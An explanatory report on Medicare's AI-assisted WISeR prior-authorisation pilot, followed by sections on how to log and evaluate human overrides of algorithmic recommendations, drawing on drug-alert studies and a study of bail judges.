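Several of the conditions are in doubt in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a large pilot in Medicare. Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to seek *prior authorisation*, or approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, some knee operations for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a private contractor uses AI to help review the requests. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

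CMS has a reasonable case for trying this. In its founding notice, CMS (2025) cited an estimate that 25% of US health spending is waste, meaning that it could be cut without harming anyone's health. Spending on some of the chosen services also varies in ways that patients' needs alone can't easily explain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, and attributes the gap to both prices and frequency of use. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection.

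CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the coverage rules stay the same and that doctors who get approval know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

A doctor can send a request to the contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. If the contractor refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can still treat the patient after warning them that Medicare may not pay. Medicare then denies the claim, and the doctor or the patient can appeal. Doctors who don't want to ask in advance can treat first, but the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

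The right to appeal therefore begins only after treatment. A patient who goes without treatment because they cannot risk the bill has no denied claim to appeal, and depends on the doctor to resubmit the request.

### Who can reject what

CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This protects patients from refusals that no human has considered, but it means paying for some treatments that a clinician might have questioned. It also makes approval easier than refusal, since an approval may not need a clinician.

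The protection the review gives depends on how long the clinicians have for each file, what they see, and how free they are to disagree. There is little public information about this. In a letter to CMS, published in June by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats asked how many of the discussions with treating doctors involved a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty. Doctors had reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule a discussion, and then a week or more for it to take place.

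Nobody who handles the claim outside the contractor can reject the contractor's finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined this arrangement in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces in full. The regional companies still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the contractor's decision. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the contractors. It also found the pilot largely involuntary for doctors, who can choose when the review happens but cannot avoid it.

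The health department, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance and did not change anyone's rights. GAO disagreed and found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. GAO's finding was about procedure, and it did not find that the contractors were making wrong decisions. It also acknowledged the requirement that clinicians make the final refusals.

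### How the contractors earn their money

The regional companies are reimbursed for the cost of reviewing claims, while WISeR contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves. Under its payment rules, CMS bases the payment for each qualifying refusal on average regional spending for that treatment, and it pays nothing for an approval. According to GAO, the American Medical Association warned CMS that this arrangement could lead contractors to refuse necessary care.

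CMS has tried to offset the incentive. A contractor forfeits its payment for a refusal if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or wins an appeal. It bears the cost of processing every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient, however often the doctor tries. CMS also audits decisions and may expel contractors with a high rate of errors. It cuts payments to contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, a figure that became public when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records.

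Suppose a contractor under these rules earns $100 for each refusal that stands. It correctly refuses 1,000 requests, earning $100,000, and wrongly refuses another 200. Doctors get 60 of the wrongful refusals overturned, so the contractor keeps payment for 140 and its income rises to $114,000. If CMS then cuts that by 10%, the contractor is left with $102,600, still more than if it had refused nobody wrongly. If only 100 wrongful refusals had stood, the same cut would have left it with $99,000, less than it would have earned without the errors.

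The example leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the threat of expulsion, both of which support CMS's position. But a contractor that loses its payment after a successful appeal merely earns nothing from that case. Losing the payment therefore deters wrongful refusals well only if most doctors and patients challenge them.

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, routinely require prior authorisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that more than eight in ten appeals overturned the refusal in every year it examined. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't assume that eight in ten of all refusals were wrong. The finding does suggest that many wrongful refusals would stand if fewer people appealed.

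The incentive applies to the company, but not necessarily to the clinician who signs the refusal. A contractor could shield its reviewers from the incentive by paying them a flat salary and setting no targets. CMS could go further and pay the contractor the same fee for every correct decision, whether an approval or a refusal.

### Delays, refusals and warning letters

Delaying a harmful decision can protect someone, but delays in WISeR leave patients waiting without treatment. CMS therefore excluded emergency care, inpatient-only services, and services whose delay would pose a substantial risk. Those exclusions may change, since according to EFF, a June 2025 planning document considered adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances and cancer treatment.

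Care that isn't urgent can still matter a great deal to the patient. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a quarterly injection in his spine. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He went home and came back about a month later.

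The records EFF obtained suggest that such delays were common in the first months. Contractors missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In a March feedback survey, Ohio doctors described patients in severe pain who had waited weeks for an answer. These were complaints, not a representative sample. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

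CMS had told members of Congress that early turnaround times ranged from less than a day to about three days. The House Democrats replied that CMS seemed to count the time until the contractor decided, rather than until the doctor received the tracking number needed for a claim. Both accounts could be true if the software is fast but paperwork delays the tracking number.

Letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors support that reading. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced their release in October, and Hanson describes what CMS wrote:

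| Contractor | Date in 2026 | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February | Online portal still closed after an extension to 5 February |
| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |

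CMS demanded a plan of correction from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. But doctors can't challenge a decision they never receive, and if the letter is blank, they don't know what evidence to add.

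Some of these problems were foreseeable. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and that there had been no time to test the whole process with doctors' offices. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That was the safest fallback for patients, but an approval helps only if it reaches the doctor, and some of the Ohio complaints were about cases that still had no tracking number after six weeks. A trial run with a few clinics could have exposed missing letters and closed portals before thousands of patients depended on the process.

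Refusal figures vary widely. According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, the contractor was approving about 80% of cases by the middle of the year, according to slides in Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026). That 80% must refer only to decided cases, because the contractor had also dismissed about 22% of its 45,000 cases, some because the service was outside the pilot, and was waiting for medical records in another 15%.

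A gap that large could mean that Virtix was too strict, that Innovaccer was too lenient, or that doctors in Washington sent weaker or less complete requests in the confusion of the first weeks. Nobody can tell which from the refusal rates without an independent review of a sample of files from both states.

Congress has so far left the pilot running. In July 2026 the Senate rejected a repeal attempt on a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), which Hanson reports as 46 to 50. A month earlier the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding for WISeR, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

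### Fewer treatments, for better or worse

The best evidence so far of the pilot's effects is a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. It compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country for 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Combined use of the other services was nearly 20% lower. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

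The comparison with other states makes this evidence much stronger than a before-and-after count, but it measures the combined effect of prior authorisation, AI and a new way of paying reviewers, which were all introduced at the same time. Clinicians working without software might have produced the same drop. To isolate the AI's effect, CMS would have to send some requests in the same states to reviewers who don't use AI.

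Delay may also explain part of the drop. If, hypothetically, every patient waited two weeks longer but still got treated, the first 13 weeks of the pilot would contain only 11 weeks' worth of treatments, a fall of 15%, and the next 13 weeks would look normal. Use remained lower in the second three months, so a one-time delay cannot explain the whole drop. But patients like Curry need repeated injections. If approval stretches the interval between injections from 13 weeks to 15, these patients receive 13% fewer for as long as the waits continue, even if no request is refused.

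The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The same percentage fall in use can have very different effects on patients. If 200 of every 1,000 injections used to be useless and the pilot prevents 150, use falls by 15% and Medicare spends less, whichever injections were prevented. If all 150 were useless, patients lost nothing and avoided some risk. If the pilot prevented useful and useless injections in equal proportion, patients needed 120 of the 150.

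Michael Barnett, a co-author and physician, raised the further possibility that doctors are adapting to the new system and that the extra paperwork might eventually do little to change who gets care. The narrowing gap is consistent with that idea, but contractors clearing their early backlogs could also explain it.

To distinguish wasteful care from needed care, researchers would have to follow the patients, for example by comparing pain, emergency visits and painkiller prescriptions between pilot states and others. Independent clinicians could also judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the contractors' decisions. This would show how often the contractors were right about the requests they received, but the sample would exclude patients whose doctors never made a request because they decided it was not worth the trouble.

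## What should be logged for each case?

The refusal rates in Medicare's WISeR pilot could not show whether one contractor was too strict or another too lenient, because rates don't measure whether each refusal was right. To judge that, an organisation needs to know what the software advised, what the decision-maker did, and what happened to the person afterwards. An *override log* records all three for each case. It has to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because an office that records only overrides will miss the cases in which staff should have overruled the software and didn't.

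### One complete record

Suppose a benefits office pilots software that recommends either paying an application or investigating it first. An applicant declares a monthly wage of €1,240, but the employer has filed the wage twice by mistake, so the software receives €2,480 from the wage register and recommends an investigation. The caseworker spots the duplicate, pays at once, and asks for a bank statement to be safe. The complete record of this invented case might look like this:

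| Field | Entry | What the office can't find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case code | B-20417 | Which later appeal or outcome belongs to this decision |
| Decision-maker code | C-08 | Whether staff change their habits as they get used to the software |
| Times (UTC) | 4 May 2026: score 09:02:11, display 09:10:40, decision 09:17:05 | Whether the decision came before or after the advice |
| Inputs as the software received them | Declared wage €1,240; wage register €2,480; household of three | Whether bad advice came from bad data |
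| Model version and cut-off | Version 2.3; cut-off 0.60 | Which version the results describe |
| Recommendation and score | Investigate before paying; 0.71 | Whether the advice was right, and what another cut-off would have done |
| Shown, and chance of being shown | Yes; 80% | Whether cases with and without visible advice are comparable |
| Opened | Yes, 09:11:02 | Whether staff rejected the advice or never read it |
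| Judgement before display | Pay | Whether the advice changed anyone's mind |
| Final decision | Pay now; request one bank statement | How much of the advice the caseworker followed |
| Reason | Wrong data: employer filed the wage twice | What to repair |
| Time taken | 6 min 3 s after opening | Whether staff had time to think |
| Reversal or appeal | None by 4 November 2026 | Whether anyone later undid the decision |
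| Outcome, source and date | Benefit correct; random file check of 20 October 2026, corrected 3 November | Whether the decision was right |

If the log recorded only "overridden", the office could not tell whether the caseworker had been careless or the software had been wrong. From the full record, it can see that the software was wrong because of a fault in the wage register, and that, before seeing the advice, the caseworker already intended to pay. The advice may still have prompted the request for a bank statement.

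### Fields that are easy to leave out

The log should store the model's inputs even when the office already has a case file, because the file can change. By October the employer has withdrawn the second filing, and the file shows the correct wage. Anyone who reran the model on that file would probably get a recommendation to pay, and would find no trace of the fault.

The cut-off needs its own entry because a manager can change it without touching the model. If the office lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 halfway through the pilot, applications that score 0.55 move from "pay" to "investigate". The grounds for investigating these applications are weaker, so staff will probably reject more of the advice. Without the cut-off in each record, it would look as if staff had become less willing to follow the advice.

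The chance that a case gets visible advice matters when a lottery decides which cases get it and the odds differ between places or months. Suppose the software has no effect at all. A northern office handles hard cases, 30% of which end badly, and shows the advice in 80% of them. A southern office handles easier cases, 10% of which end badly, and shows the advice in 20% of them. If each office has 1,000 cases, the software will appear to do great harm, because 26% of the cases with visible advice end badly (240 in the north and 20 in the south), against 14% of the rest (60 and 80).

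An analyst who knows each case's probability of being assigned to its group can correct this by weighting the case by one divided by that probability. A northern case with visible advice counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 cases, and a southern one counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted figure is then 20% for both groups.

Many hospitals could use *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health-data standards body HL7, for such a log, but it doesn't record whether anyone opened the advice. It describes how a records system displays advice on a "card" and reports what the doctor did with it. If the doctor ignores the card, the system reports nothing, partly because the doctor may still act on it later. The supplier of the advice therefore can't distinguish an ignored card from one that never appeared on the screen. An office that wants to detect *alert fatigue*, where people ignore warnings because too many have proved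 unhelpful, has to do its own logging of whether advice was displayed and opened.

The decision-maker's code and the times show the order in which each person handled their cases. This order matters because, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a doctor's first use of a tool may go quite differently from the hundredth, and long use may also change how the doctor decides without it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of such tools that they reviewed dealt with this. If the log has no code for the decision-maker, nobody can check for such changes afterwards.

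Time taken is weaker evidence, since a caseworker may leave a file open over lunch. Very short times are more useful, because someone who closes 40 flagged files in 20 minutes has probably not read them.

### Hidden recommendations

An office that hides the software's advice in some cases, to compare them with the rest, still has to run the software on those cases and store the results. Wang and Baiocchi describe software used this way as "silently deployed". Without the stored results, the office can't tell in which hidden cases the software would have recommended an investigation, and those are the right cases to compare with the ones where a recommendation to investigate was shown.

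In a trial in 15 American primary care clinics, software alerted doctors to patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and recommended a drug and a blood test. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the alert or not, and the software silently recorded the alerts that were not shown. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who saw the alert acted in line with it 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see it. The alert's effect was therefore about 15 percentage points. With records only from the doctors who saw the alert, the researchers would not have known that most of those doctors' actions would probably have happened anyway.

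### Unflagged cases

Software that flags suspicious cases also implicitly recommends leaving all the others alone. If the office logs only flagged cases, it can count false alarms but not missed cases. Canada's questionnaire for government projects now covers this risk. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the new wording, under which departments must rate the possible impact on people "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system".

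Recording the score of every unflagged case takes little effort, but normally nobody investigates these cases, so the office doesn't learn which ones the software missed. It can estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and investigators find that 400 of the flags were right. The office then checks 300 of the 9,000 unflagged applications and finds that 6, or 2%, needed an investigation. That suggests the software missed about 180 cases and caught about 400 out of 580, or 69%.

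The estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 390, so the software caught somewhere between half and 86% of the cases that needed investigation. Even if the check had found no missed cases, there could plausibly have been as many as 90. An office that needs a more precise estimate has to check more files. It can concentrate on files that scored just below the cut-off, as long as it logs each file's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

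The sample of cases checked by hand has to be random. Canada's Employment Insurance programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, for example when new information arrives about someone's earnings. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest. Officers check a random selection of the "no change" cases by hand and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about. Inquiries alone would be a poor test, because someone who is underpaid may not know it.

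The department reports that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims that need no change. If this means 90% of its "no change" predictions are right, one in ten closures is wrong, and some of the affected claimants are owed money. If it means the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change, the share of wrong closures could be much lower or higher. The random checks measure that share directly.

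Checkers should not know which files the software flagged, because they may search those files harder, as Dutch officials reviewing childcare claims may have done. An office can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged files in one pile. It should also keep the check light, for example by using documents it already holds, since people in the sample have given no cause for suspicion.

### When has someone followed a recommendation?

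*Adherence* is the extent to which the final decision matches the recommendation. A yes-or-no field isn't enough to record it, because many decisions follow the advice only partly. For example, the caseworker in the invented record overrode the recommendation by refusing to delay payment, but still followed part of it by seeking more evidence.

HL7's standard allows only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". A card can contain several suggestions, and the system lists which ones the doctor accepted, but there is no outcome for accepting a suggestion in altered form. HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, part of the draft of the next version, keeps the same two values. It is safer to store the recommended action and the final action separately and work out adherence afterwards. The office can then apply a stricter or looser rule to the same records. In Samal and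 colleagues' data, for instance, an order placed outside the alert was labelled as matching if the drug, route and form were the same, regardless of dose. That rule would be too loose for a drug whose dose determines whether it helps or harms.

A doctor can also click "accept" without following the advice. In the kidney trial, clicking it sent the alert's preselected orders to a kind of shopping cart, where the doctor still had to sign them. The alert offered the blood test all 1,243 times it appeared. Doctors accepted the test 28.2% of the time but signed only 32.5% of the orders they had accepted, so about 9% of the alerts resulted in a signed order through the alert. That figure leaves out doctors who closed the alert and ordered the test elsewhere. To include them, the office has to take the final decision from the system where it takes effect, such as the prescription or payment system.

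A signed order doesn't always mean that the doctor intended to prescribe the drug. In four cases, a doctor appears to have signed a drug order by mistake, and the patient reported the error. One of these patients found the blood-pressure drug losartan on a list of their medicines but had never taken it. Any rule that matches the doctor's action to the recommendation would count this order as full adherence. Only the later cancellation and its reason show the mistake.

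People sometimes make a decision before they see the advice. The kidney alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, and some doctors who dismissed it wrote "done" or "already discussed". They agreed with the advice, but their dismissals were logged as overrides. If the log records when the advice appeared and when the person acted, an analyst can put such cases in a separate "already decided" category when measuring how people respond to advice. A comparison between cases where the advice was shown and cases where it was hidden should still include them, because the hidden group contains similar cases that can't be identified in the same way.

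The log also needs a category for postponements. In 14.6% of cases doctors chose "remind me next visit", which did not require a reason. Samal and colleagues suggest that some were short of time and others were using the option to dismiss the alert. Linking each postponed alert to what happened at the next visit can help separate these explanations.

### What override reasons are worth

A recorded reason for an override can show an office what to repair, but people often enter one only because the screen will not close without it. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million drug alerts that staff at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode between 2015 and 2017. The recorded reason was "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7% of cases and "physician approved override", which only restates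 that the physician overrode the alert, in another 43.3%. Staff typed an explanation in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

A decision can be sound even when the reason recorded for it is useless. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The figure for all overrides may be higher, because about 80% of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, but the reviewers took similar numbers from most types of alert and included only 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Weighting each type by how often staff overrode it raises the figure to about 87%, though this estimate depends heavily on those 37. Many duplicate-drug warnings were of little use. For example, a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose could set off several. But the pharmacists judged only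 62% of the overrides of drug-allergy alerts appropriate, and 43% for newly recorded allergies. The stated reasons would not have led anyone to these more dangerous cases.

With more specific menus, the problem is that the chosen reason may not be true. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), and another 16.9% of responses were "will adjust dose as recommended". If the doctors did what they said, about 61% of the overrides were partial adherence, but they may have just picked the most respectable item on the menu, which would make the reasons of little use. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate, which suggests that reasons can't be taken at face value. An office can check whether the promised blood test or new dose appears in later records.

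Clinicians may also override the same recommendation for very different reasons. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish five: the clinician may know something that the software doesn't, disagree on the same facts, lack the time or tools, follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. They imagine 50 doctors who are advised to start patients on a heart-failure drug, 35 of whom decline because they are unsure how to prescribe it. A designer who concluded that the advice was bad would withdraw it, although the doctors needed training. Singh and colleagues developed the scheme at a care company, Altitude, and had not yet published a test of it. They also acknowledge that clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so an analyst has to infer the reason from patterns, such as one clinic declining a drug that the others prescribe.

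An office can get better reasons from staff by asking for them less often. It might request a full explanation in a random tenth of cases, including those where staff accepted the recommendation, and let staff close the rest with "no reason given". The menu of reasons should describe causes that someone can act on, such as "data wrong" or "applicant gave new information". The office can also shuffle the menu to check whether staff read it. If the first item is always the most popular, regardless of which it is, they are not reading the list.

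### Corrections, clocks and late outcomes

The log should be *append-only*, which means people can add entries but not change or delete old ones. To correct a mistake, someone adds an entry that points to the old one and gives the new value, the time, the author and the reason. In the invented record, the file checker relied on the doubled wage and wrote on 20 October that the office had overpaid the applicant by €310. A colleague added a correction on 3 November. If the office had decided on 25 October to pause the pilot because of the €310 figure, the log would still contain that figure, whereas overwriting it would have made the pause look baseless.

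An append-only log also makes it harder for a supplier or manager to make the results look better by editing old entries. For further protection, software can add to each entry a *hash*, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later hash, and an auditor can detect this by checking the log against a separate copy of the latest hash. Names and other personal details belong in a separate store, so that the office can delete them when the law requires it without invalidating the hashes.

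Clock errors can reverse the order of events. If the server that displays the advice runs three minutes fast, a caseworker who decides two minutes after seeing it will appear to have decided one minute before, and the case will wrongly count as "already decided". Synchronising the clocks largely prevents this, and numbering the events within each case in sequence provides a check. HL7 requires times in UTC, which avoids the repeated hour when local clocks go back in autumn. Its standard also allows a system to report the same card several times, so an analyst has to group reports by card before counting them.

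The software should write its version into each record when it produces the score, because updates may reach offices at different times. If a supplier releases an update on Monday but two branch offices don't receive it until Thursday, an analyst who infers the version from the release date would assign three days of those offices' cases to the wrong model.

Outcomes often arrive months after the decision, and an empty field can mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody has looked, or that it is too early to tell. Suppose an office has made 1,000 decisions and has outcomes for 300, of which 30 were bad. Treating the empty fields as good outcomes gives a failure rate of 3%, and leaving them out gives 10%. Either figure may be far off, because bad cases tend to come to light first, through complaints. The log should distinguish "pending", "checked, no problem found" and "could not be traced".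 It should also give the date of each entry and its source, since a tribunal's ruling, a random check and an applicant's phone call are not equally reliable.

Each case also needs the same follow-up period, such as six months. Otherwise the software will seem to improve over the pilot merely because there has been less time to discover its recent mistakes. Some outcomes will remain unknown, since an office that refuses a benefit cannot observe what would have happened if it had paid.

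### Logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, the main international standard on the subject, covers logging in all kinds of AI systems. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises a draft of the standard. The draft requires systems to log events during normal operation, when automatic monitoring detects a problem, and when a person intervenes. The logs must include errors and how the system handled them, times, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user. The table of contents in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, also lists inputs outside the system's intended range and gradual changes in the model's behaviour as triggers for a log entry.

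These contents are mostly what an engineer needs to reconstruct a fault. According to VDE, the draft sets no fixed format but includes a sample data structure that organisations can adapt. A log could contain everything in VDE's summary and still lack the caseworker's earlier judgement, the chance that the recommendation was shown, and what happened to the applicant. An organisation that runs a pilot has to specify those fields itself, preferably in the contract with the supplier.

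The standard was also unfinished in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, dates the international text 2026 but still labels the European version a final draft.

Canada's federal departments have to publish their answers to the government's questionnaire, which lets outsiders see gaps they could not otherwise see. The Government of Canada advises departments to have the system's record of recommendations or decisions at hand when they fill in the questionnaire. For the Employment Insurance model, the department answered that its records do not show who an authorised decision-maker is and that staff have no channel for feedback on the system. It also answered that its records identify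 the version behind each decision and that it logs overrides. But a "yes" to logging overrides does not show whether the department counts partial ones, records reasons, or ever links an override to its outcome.

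## Do people improve on the recommendations they override?

An office that logs its overrides can easily calculate its *override rate*, the share of the software's recommendations that staff reject, but this rate is little evidence of how good their judgement is. Staff may reject most of the advice because it is bad, or because they have stopped reading it. If they reject almost none, they may agree with the advice or simply accept it without reading it.

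Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. These rates could mean that the alerts are poor and doctors are handling them well, since a doctor who rejects a useless alert has done the right thing. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually cite the range as evidence of a problem.

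### When experts judge the overrides

Experts can judge whether clinicians were right to override a recommendation by reviewing the patients' records. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of them appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a sixth put them at risk of heart damage.

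Staff at the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied overrode 95% of alerts. Yet reviewers judged a larger share of the sampled overrides appropriate there than in the primary care practices, although the alerts and the sampling differed.

Even a high share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence of good judgement. Where most alerts are useless, someone who rejects them at random will usually be right. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts from an emergency department and found only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. A doctor who decided by tossing a coin would have been right in about 93% of the overrides. (The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the department's alerts as a whole may have been more useful.)

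To tell skill from luck, reviewers have to examine accepted alerts too, as they did in that department. If 7% of both the accepted and the overridden alerts matter, the doctors are not distinguishing the alerts that matter from those that don't. They are doing it well if the figures are 30% for accepted alerts and 1% for overridden ones.

Overrides that experts judge inappropriate seem to be associated with more harm. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriately overridden alerts, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriately overridden ones. But reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may judge the override more severely, which would exaggerate the difference.

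### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares what happened under each bail judge with what would probably have happened under the software's recommendations, so it doesn't rely on expert opinion. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report on each defendant with separate risk scores for missing court and for a new arrest. The software recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

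Some of these overrides may have had nothing to do with predicting risk. A judge can accept the software's ranking of defendants but want to release more of them than its designers did. Such a judge will normally see more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends) without being any worse at predicting it, so a simple comparison of misconduct rates would make leniency look like lack of skill.

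Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is *M* − *A*, where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and *A* is the rate among the people the software would have released. A judge who follows the software's ranking but moves the cut-off releases the same people as the software would, so the difference is zero. A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the software.

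*A* includes people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe whether they would have misbehaved if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. As a result, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

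The court's rota made a better estimate possible. Judges worked in shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 13% misbehave. Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 14%, which is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained.

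If lenient judges had tended to get lower-risk defendants, the line would have reflected their caseloads and the estimate would have been wrong. The researchers checked that defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ between judges after accounting for the shift. They then repeated the calculation for many risk-score cut-offs to get a result for the software at every judge's release rate.

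On average, the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the software's recommendations, or about 24 more people per 1,000 released. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the software and 10% did better. The 2.4-point average comes from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 includes the 90% and 10% figures but no average.

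The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Judges could do worse than random because they seem to have detained many people who were less risky than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% misbehaved, but an estimated 14.7% would have if the court had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 misbehaved, and about 15 would have if they had released all 100.

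Money bail may explain part of this result. In the 2022 version of the study, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting only people released without money bail as released. Nearly all judges still did worse than the software, but only 8% did worse than chance. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 may misjudge who can pay, so a low-risk defendant stays in jail for lack of money while a riskier one goes home. The researchers caution that they can't know whether a judge set a bail amount to detain someone.

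Judges who did well overrode the software about as often as judges who did badly, so a court could not have identified the good ones by their override rates. Ranking them by results would also have been difficult, because the average judge in the study released only about 500people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can shift a judge's rate by about three points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and software. Luck does not explain all of the differences between judges, however, since their performance in the first half of their cases correlated with their performance in the second half at 0.64 after allowing for noise.

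### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

The comparison counts only misconduct. A judge might release a mother of young children and detain a single man with a slightly lower risk, because detention would do more damage to her family. Even if the judge predicted both risks perfectly, this choice would count as worse than the software's in the study. The economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a related point in a paper quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, where he writes that replacing judges with algorithms has "ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker’s objective".

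Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law in this city lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. They acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may also weigh other aims.

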